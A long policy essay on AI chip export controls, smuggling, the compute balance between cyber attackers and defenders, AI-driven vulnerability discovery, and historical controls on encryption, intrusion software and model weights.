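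Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* criticised the rule for creating an artificial scarcity of chips in about 150 countries and letting a few American companies distribute the limited supply. Relying on those companies would have mattered to a defence ministry even with enough chips available, because renting chips from a foreign company is less secure than owning them. Winter-Levy expected little effect on most countries, since few had the means to build large AI data centres.

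The Diffusion Rule would probably have reduced threatened democracies' military capability only slightly, while making it harder for China and Russia to obtain chips through third countries. The objection that it insulted allies is stronger than the objection that it would have left them defenceless.

The caps never took effect. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply, and called it burdensome, according to Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks. The administration also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

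### The rules in December 2026

The withdrawal left the rental loophole open for another eighteen months. Data centres in countries such as Singapore could still buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. But exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out.

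The administration also relaxed the rules on direct sales. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best, in return for a quarter of the proceeds, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limit China to half the number of any such chip that American customers receive, and require the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

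From December 2025 to May 2026, officials approved licences for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee figures cited by Reuters. Fewer may have arrived, because China's government had told some companies to buy H200s only in special circumstances. Nvidia has since stopped selling them under licence, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*.

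The rule of 19 November 2026 finally addressed chip rental. An exporter needs a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million points of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or stop serving those customers. Chips used only to recommend products or content are exempt, so a Chinese social media company can keep renting them.

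The new rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for companies the US government has already approved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states are not among these six countries. Israel can face supply problems because its chip designers cannot become "authorized" under the rule, so unless they already hold a separate approval, the factories that make their advanced chips need a licence to deliver them. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption.

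Congress may soon tighten the controls further with three bills that are not yet law. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which is one generation newer than the H200. The Chip Security Act would require ways to detect smuggling, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

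### How much compute China has

Researchers usually convert China's mixture of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic power. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an October report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put the rented share of China's compute at 24 per cent. These figures imply a total of a little over four million H100-equivalents, including rented chips.

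ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese developers rent a fifth of their compute overall, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters. Ending the rentals could therefore hurt Chinese developers more than the overall share suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would extend the American lead by about six months, provided the Commerce Department enforces it. Mint quotes the historian Chris Miller as saying that even half-hearted enforcement would make a big difference.

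Chinese-made chips add less computing power than sales figures suggest. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. These figures don't account for differences in power between chips. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. At its first-half rate, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips in a year. If each had an eighth of the power of Nvidia's best chip, their combined power would equal that of about 140,000 of those Nvidia chips.

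This agrees with the Institute for Progress estimate that Feith cited, which put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

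The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chip controls have evidently limited China's computing capacity much more than the quality of its models. Distillation of American models and smuggled chips probably each explain part of the difference.

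### Smuggling and location checks

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute at the time. The low estimate is close to what indictments and press investigations document. The higher estimates depend on the amount of undetected smuggling, which is necessarily uncertain.

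China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as different ways of recording where goods come from, but this one is unusually large.

The Chip Security Act is meant to make such diversion easier to detect. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including inspections, declarations by the owner and signal-based location checks. In a signal check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that fast to a server in Singapore cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500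 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could also cause it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. On 30 November, however, the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can track their chips' location. This makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to believe.

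A feasible check can still be easy to evade. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise ones. A smuggler who knows the date could borrow chips for the day. Rehman has no legal training, but the point relies more on common sense than on law. The bill also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

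During the Cold War, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. Both companies came from COCOM countries and disguised what they were selling. A few machines were enough because each could make many propellers. A country that wants to compete in AI needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so export controls can still limit how much it can do even if some shipments get through.

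### Chips in Russian weapons

A weapon such as a drone may need only one small chip. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding Nvidia Jetson modules in Russian V2U attack drones, where they help to recognise targets. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in showing that sanctions are being evaded, but it published details of the parts it had found. A Jetson is a computer the size of a bank card that hobbyists and robot makers buy for a few hundred dollars. It has far less computing power than a data-centre chip, and the caps in the Diffusion Rule would not have affected it.

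The United States bans exports of these modules to Russia, but intermediaries in other countries can buy them and send them on. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* lists companies in Türkiye, China, India, Malaysia and Singapore among those that Washington added to a trade blacklist in one round, for reasons that included diverting American goods to Russia. The ban raises Russia's costs but does not keep the modules out of its drones. It still favours Ukraine, which can order the modules openly, while Russia has to find a new intermediary whenever Washington blocks one. There seems to be no public evidence that large AI data-centre chips directly support Russian weapons.

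### Could the controls protect Taiwan?

Supporters of the controls are mostly concerned with China. Their argument as it applies to Taiwan, with the intermediate steps filled in, is roughly this:

1. China might attack Taiwan, and more capable AI would improve its chance of success.
2. Developing such AI and using it widely requires very large numbers of advanced chips.
3. The controls leave China with far fewer of these chips than it would otherwise have.
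4. Taiwan and the countries likely to help it can buy them freely.
5. The controls therefore weaken a possible attacker without weakening the defenders.

If the premises are true, the export controls have the opposite effect to the arms embargo on Bosnia, because they restrict the side with the larger army. The fourth premise is secure, because Taiwan was in the favoured tier even under the Diffusion Rule and its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

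Some evidence for the third comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says the controls forced the company to give up a Chinese market worth $50 billion. If Nvidia's best chips cost about $50,000 each, that amount would buy a million of them, at least six times Huawei's estimated production in 2026. Critics cannot easily argue both that the controls cost Nvidia this much and that they hardly affect China.

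The second premise is more doubtful. Armed forces probably need only a small part of a country's compute, and the Chinese government can give them priority. Two per cent of four million H100-equivalents is 80,000, more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most middle-tier countries in total. A shortage would hurt online shops and chatbots long before it hurt the army. Feith answers that scale is an advantage in frontier AI, since a developer with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments. On this view, China's army has plenty of chips but has to run worse models on them. That lag is currently about six months, which would help Taiwan only if it and its allies used the time well.

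The controls might make invading Taiwan slightly more attractive to China. An invasion that stopped production at Taiwanese factories would badly hurt Chinese companies if they depended on those factories for AI chips, but companies that already cannot buy the chips have less to lose. This effect is probably small, because China would lose many other kinds of trade in a war over Taiwan, but it is a reason not to assume that harming a rival always improves safety.

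### Lost sales and Chinese self-sufficiency

Chip companies have been the loudest opponents. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, called the Diffusion Rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry", and Nvidia also lobbied hard against it. According to Senator Jim Banks, Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against a different bill, which he sponsored, that would have given American buyers priority. These companies know the market well, but they profit from the sales they defend. Some supporters have interests too. Anthropic, whose chief executive publicly praised the Diffusion Rule's approach, competes with Chinese developers.

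When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the chips that China cannot buy to other customers, which weakens the objection about lost sales. Nvidia then loses the difference between what the Chinese customer and the new one would pay, not the full price. Similarly, according to Mint, American companies may take over some of the rented chips in Malaysia once Chinese customers have to leave. The objection will become much stronger if supply one day exceeds demand elsewhere.

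A more serious worry is that the controls push China to make its own chips and eventually sell them to the rest of the world. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers in the figures above increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. In September 2025 Huang warned that China was "nanoseconds behind". But China has pursued self-sufficiency even when the United States allowed sales. When the United States let Nvidia resume H20 exports in 2025, China reportedly barred its companies from buying the chip.

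Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, which favours the controls, argues that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand even at peak production because manufacturing bottlenecks limit its output. American chips would then add to China's total compute rather than replace Huawei's chips. This argument is convincing for the next year or two but less so for the 2030s, because the controls raise Chinese companies' expected profits and so give them a reason to invest now in removing those bottlenecks.

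Much therefore depends on whether China can import memory chips and the machines for making chips. The Match Act would make these imports harder, but the burden would fall largely on allied companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced of these machines, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the bill, the United States would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply its controls abroad.

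The United States tried something similar outside COCOM in 1982, when it banned European companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts anyway, and President Reagan lifted the ban within months. The United States has more power over foreign chipmakers today because almost all of them rely on American tools or software. Still, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a compromise between deals with China and strict enforcement more likely than either extreme. Under such a compromise, Dutch and Japanese companies could lose sales to protect an American lead that Washington is willing to trade away in its deals with China.

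## How much computing power attack and defence need

The United States designed its chip controls to leave China with less compute than its rivals. But even a shortage that cuts everyone's compute by the same share can favour either attackers or defenders. In the hypothetical hospital case, the staff had to check every machine, while the intruders needed only one gap.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) explains how AI could make this problem worse. Older security software costs very little to run, so a defender can use it on every machine. The most capable AI models cost much more to run, and they do better when they run for longer. If the best models become too expensive to use everywhere, defenders will have to leave gaps that attackers can still afford to look for.

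Withers presents this as a possibility. He thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it lets them respond at machine speed and watch very large networks. He was writing about rising costs rather than restrictions, but a restriction that made compute scarcer for everyone would raise costs in the same way. He supports the chip controls on China because making an adversary pay more for compute hurts it more when attacks need more compute.

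### An invented example

Suppose a company uses thousands of software components, and 5 per cent of them have a serious flaw. The company has just enough compute to check them all with an AI model, and it repairs every flaw. An attacker with enough compute to check 20 components at random then finds nothing.

If both sides have half as much compute, the company checks half of its components, which leaves 2.5 per cent of the total flawed. The attacker tries only 10 components, but the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22 per cent. The table gives the results for other cuts.

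| Compute left to each side | Components still flawed | Components tried | Chance that the attacker finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| 75% | 1.25% | 15 | 17% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10 | 22% |
| 25% | 3.75% | 5 | 17% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2 | 9% |

A moderate cut does the most harm here, because a very deep cut leaves the attacker barely able to search. If the attacker can afford the higher price and keeps trying 20 components while the company can check only half, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 40 per cent.

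The result depends heavily on how much the company could check originally. If it could check only 40 per cent of its components, halving both sides' compute lowers the attacker's chance from about 46 per cent to about 34 per cent. With these figures, the cut helps the attacker only if the company could originally check more than about two thirds of its components.

Spare capacity also changes the result, as it did for the bank in the earlier example. A company with twice the compute it needs can lose half of it without becoming less secure.

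Sharing software components also reduces the compute that defence needs. If 1,000 companies use the same component, its maintainer can check and repair it once for all of them, using a thousandth of the compute they would need if each company checked its own copy. An attacker needs just as much compute to find a flaw as before, but any flaw the maintainer misses will work against all 1,000 companies.

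### What attacks and searches cost

The coverage argument matters little unless compute is expensive, and a single attack run is cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word) for each attempt at a hacking exercise. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

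Longer runs help, as Withers assumed. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million let the newest models reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 14 hours, up from about two hours. Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones did.

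But the success rate rises slowly, by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. On that curve it would succeed about 25 per cent of the time with 25 million. An attacker who lost half its compute could therefore attack as many targets as before, with half the tokens for each, and keep about four fifths of its successes. A defender could likewise check every component more briefly instead of leaving half of them unchecked, so the invented example probably overstates the harm from an equal cut. The attacker can still concentrate its effort, and by spending $1,000 on one component it may find a flaw that a defender missed after spending $10 on each of several thousand.

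Searching real software for flaws costs more than the single run that finds one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic ran its model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

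A company that relied on 500 programs of this size would have to pay up to $10 million to search them all this way, while an attacker could search just one. This argument about coverage is much weaker if defenders share the cost of searching. Anthropic spent about $10,000 on a similar search of FFmpeg, which nearly every major service that handles video relies on. If a thousand of those services split that cost, each would pay $10.

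Defenders also don't need to check everything equally thoroughly. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then started with the highest-rated files. Attackers can do this too, but it saves more computing power for whichever side has more code to check.

Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has also fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that pace the price halves in less than four months, so a restriction that doubled it would set a defender back by about that long. But the newest models remain expensive, and a defender using last year's model may face an attacker using a current one.

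### Advantages that defenders have

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more AI chips. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the big cloud companies own enormous numbers of chips and have their own networks to protect. Defenders also control the software and can check it before release, when attackers cannot yet reach it. Carlini and colleagues expect this to give defenders the advantage in the long term, but warn that attackers could gain more in the short term.

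Access to source code helps defenders less than it used to. Anyone can read open-source code, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can analyse closed programs without their source code. Maintainers still have test suites, knowledge of how people use the software and the authority to release a fix.

With these advantages, large technology companies are like the company with spare capacity in the example, so an equal cut would probably do little damage to their security. But Saxe counts all defenders together, which hides how unevenly they share these resources. A cloud company's chips protect a hospital only if the company checks software the hospital uses or the hospital can afford to rent the chips.

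### Finding flaws and repairing them

Compute matters less to defenders if they already find more flaws than they can repair. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI has made suspected flaws cheap, so the shortage is now of people who can confirm, repair and release. Their cost per accepted report is, in words,

(search + confirmation + preparing the repair + review and release) ÷ number of confirmed flaws.

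Searching for vulnerabilities is the only part of the work that depends mainly on compute. Anthropic used a model that preceded Mythos to search the Firefox browser and sent its developer, Mozilla, 112 reports. All of them described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues, but Mozilla accepted only 22 as security vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that confirming 112 reports would cost $5,600 to $56,000 in expert time, and they assume that a search of this size would cost $5,000 to $20,000. If both costs were at the top of their ranges, doubling the price of compute would raise the total by about a quarter. These figures are illustrative because neither company has published its actual costs.

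Open-source projects have fallen behind in repairing reported flaws. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 that had been repaired, according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). Many of the reports were probably recent, and Anthropic says the usual convention allows 90 days before disclosure. But some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by longform.social.

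Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Five months after it started, VulnCheck found that only 9.8 per cent of the open-source findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8 per cent had been repaired, so most were still waiting for someone to confirm and report them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of repairs suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

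Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* reports that Microsoft and GitHub's AI system flagged 9,791 possible problems in six open-source projects. The companies removed duplicates, had specialists check the rest, and sent maintainers 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. By 15 November 2026, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported problems.

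Large companies seem to cope better. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations in Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which could not join. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing group more than doubled the number of flaws it disclosed, and it repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Even these organisations may have a backlog. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

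Mosk also found that attackers exploited a much smaller share of the Glasswing group's flaws within a month of disclosure. But the number they exploited did not change, and disclosures more than doubled, which by itself would cut the share by more than half. So the study is good evidence that attackers did not take advantage of the extra disclosures, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer.

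Giving AI agents more compute does not yet produce many more successful repairs. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks for about $6,500, or less than $3 per attempt. As the budget per task rose from $5 towards $25, results soon stopped improving. Many of the repairs prevented the original crash but failed tests of how the program handled harmless input. Attack runs, by contrast, still improve at budgets of tens of millions of tokens.

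This gives restriction an advantage that is missing from the coverage argument. A team might find 200 flaws a month with AI but be able to repair only 50. If everyone's compute is halved, the team finds 100 and still repairs 50, while an attacker, who has nothing to repair, can search only half as much. If the team could repair all 200, the same cut would leave 100 flaws unrepaired each month because the team would no longer find them.

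Even the overloaded team is somewhat worse off, because it has fewer flaws from which to choose the 50 most dangerous. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), which models the backlog mathematically, concludes that an overloaded team's security depends heavily on which flaws it picks. When AI multiplies discoveries, the team can keep its backlog stable only by raising its repair capacity in proportion or reducing the number of findings that need action.

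Finding flaws without repairing them can also be dangerous, because a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws is very valuable to a thief (Sistany, 2026, *After Cheap Discovery*). Sistany also argues that teams tend to repair the easy flaws first and leave those built into a system's design, which are often the most useful to attackers. However, some easy repairs fix very serious flaws.

A fix protects only those who install it. Sistany cites Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to install the fix.

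### The worst-placed defenders

Volunteer maintainers lack time above all. OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet's traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Over the past year, about one report in ten led to a published vulnerability, but someone had to read and answer all of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped accepting security reports for the whole of July 2026 to rest. Even Google suspended its reward programme for reporting flaws in open-source software in October after a surge of invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

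A general shortage of compute might relieve these volunteers by reducing the number of reports, but it would also make it harder for them to run their own checks. Pesoli and colleagues note that many already cannot afford these checks, and want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for the searches and to send maintainers confirmed flaws with tested repairs.

Hospitals mostly run software that other people write, so they have to wait for a fix and then install it without interrupting care. Installing fixes can be expensive. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, reports an IBM and Red Hat estimate for a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool. Fixing it separately in 285,000 business applications would cost $712.5 million and take 5.7 million hours of work, or $2,500 and 20 hours per application. More computing power for finding flaws would do little to reduce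 that expense or work.

Small organisations are also the most likely victims of automated attacks. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Many hospitals and local authorities probably have such systems.

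Small states have particular difficulty checking all the software they depend on. Much of it is the same as everyone else's, and they benefit when a large company repairs it. But a tax system or health register built for one country has no other users to share the work of checking it, and the government may have only a few specialists and little compute of its own. In 2022 extortionists disrupted Costa Rica's finance ministry so badly that the government declared a national emergency, and a second attack soon forced the public health service to shut down its computer systems. If compute became scarcer for everyone, a criminal group could still have enough to search one such system for flaws, but the government would need enough to protect all of them.

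## Restricting model weights that can be copied

A smuggler who gets one restricted chip into China adds one chip to China's supply. Similarly, if 2 per cent of the tanks under an embargo get through, the buyer has 2 per cent of what it wanted. But someone who wants a model's weights needs to obtain only one copy, because they can then make as many more as they like at almost no cost. If 50 data centres hold the weights of a restricted model, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing a copy in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

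A spy agency that stole model weights would probably keep them to itself, so a lone extortionist would gain nothing from the theft. But if a thief publishes the weights, or a foreign developer publishes a model that is just as good, everyone who can run the model can use its capabilities.

Something similar happened in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built around a flaw in Windows. A month later, attackers used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so most victims were organisations that had not yet installed it.

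### Encryption for export

The United States tried to restrict another kind of information in the 1990s. It classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996, and exporters still needed licences for most of it for several years afterwards. Software companies could easily get permission only for weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys for scrambling messages and 512-bit keys for RSA, a method of setting up a secure connection. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher with about 120 workstations took eight days to break a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key.

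People who badly wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. The free program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The restriction mostly affected people who used the encryption that came with their browser, such as the customers of foreign banks.

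American officials had a reasonable argument for accepting this, because many of the criminals and foreign officials they wanted to listen to would also use whatever came with their software. The controls probably kept some careless targets' messages readable for several more years, but did little against careful ones.

The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, but the weak modes stayed in many web servers and browsers. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on these modes. An attacker positioned between a visitor and a website altered the visitor's opening message so that it requested export-grade encryption. The site replied with a 512-bit key, and a flaw in many browsers made them accept it although they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could then work out the matching private key in about seven hours on rented computers, for about $100. Many sites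 kept the same weak key until someone restarted the server, so one calculation could expose many visitors. More than a third of encrypted websites with trusted certificates still accepted the weak mode, including the NSA's website.

Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on keys. Most of the computation needed to break it depends only on a large prime number, which many servers share. Of the vulnerable sites, 82 per cent used the same 512-bit prime, so after about a week of preparation the researchers could break a connection to any of them in about a minute. There is little public evidence that criminals used either attack widely. But the flaws put Americans at risk too, fifteen years after the end of a policy meant to weaken only foreigners' encryption.

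### Spyware and security research

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries coordinated their export controls, added systems for creating and operating "intrusion software" to its control list. Its members wanted to stop companies such as Italy's Hacking Team from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined intrusion software roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. This definition fits spyware, but also the short programs that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

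The control covered the technology for developing intrusion software, though not the software itself, and researchers feared that this included detailed explanations of how to exploit a flaw. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the control in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers constantly discuss flaws across borders. Under the deemed export rule, even a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office could have required a licence. A licence can take weeks, during which an attacker may find the same flaw.

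Italy, which had adopted the control, gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and did not withdraw it until 2016. By then an intruder had published the company's internal files, and within days of the leak criminals had begun to exploit the unpatched flaws described in them.

The American proposal never took effect. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability reporting and responses to break-ins, and the United States later adopted a narrower rule. Governments were therefore able to largely fix the problem the researchers had found by changing the wording. A similar exemption would be much harder to write for model weights, because a researcher and an intruder would use the same file.

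### The American control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule and issued in January 2025, covered weights as well as chips. It created the classification number 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, which officials would normally refuse outside the favoured countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a favoured country could keep weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security standards. The bureau justified these strict controls on the grounds that weights are easy to copy, and it feared that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full abilities.

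The rule exempted published weights. The bureau judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks, partly because they let small research groups work on defences against cyberattacks and let governments test models for themselves. It also knew of no published model above the threshold. Users could retrain a published model without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within a quarter of the original compute or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. Closed models weaker than the best published one were also exempt, because nobody would have reason to steal them.

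These exemptions would have let an American developer publish its weights for everyone, including a Polish bank and the Russian army, without a licence. To give the weights privately to the bank, the developer would have needed a licence and probably not received one. In practice this mattered little, because few companies would give away their most valuable asset to avoid a licence application, but it meant that the control relied on developers' commercial interest in secrecy.

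Commerce stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but took much longer to repeal it. In February 2026, officials sent the White House a draft for review that would have rescinded parts of the rule, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the control on weights was still legally in effect. The bureau removed the entry in November 2026.

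In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's models through a letter to the company, not through this entry. Mayer Brown, a law firm, explains that the letter required a licence for the models and also for remote access, which the Diffusion Rule had not restricted. The government ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. None of these measures restricted published weights.

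### Meta's licence and the Chinese army

Developers can attach conditions to the weights they publish. Meta's terms for its Llama models barred military use and espionage. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built from a Llama model to answer military questions. Reuters reported this in November 2024. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the files back and had no realistic way to enforce a licence against China's army. Meta also argued that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. ChatBIT's military value was probably small, since the researchers trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues and nobody has shown that the army used it in operations.

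The licence restricted only the organisations that obeyed it. At the time, an American defence contractor could not lawfully have built the same chatbot from the same model. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, and then to those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

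Licence terms have since become less important for the strongest published models. The Beijing company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence in June 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence does not limit what people use the model for.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Keeping the best weights secret protects a capability only until published models match it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far published models lag behind closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that would normally take an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier,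 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models ten times each on longer exercises, including the simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that it had used to test Mythos Preview. On this exercise, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short tasks more, because it has only a few long exercises and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

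The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far. For the price of one Opus run, someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times.

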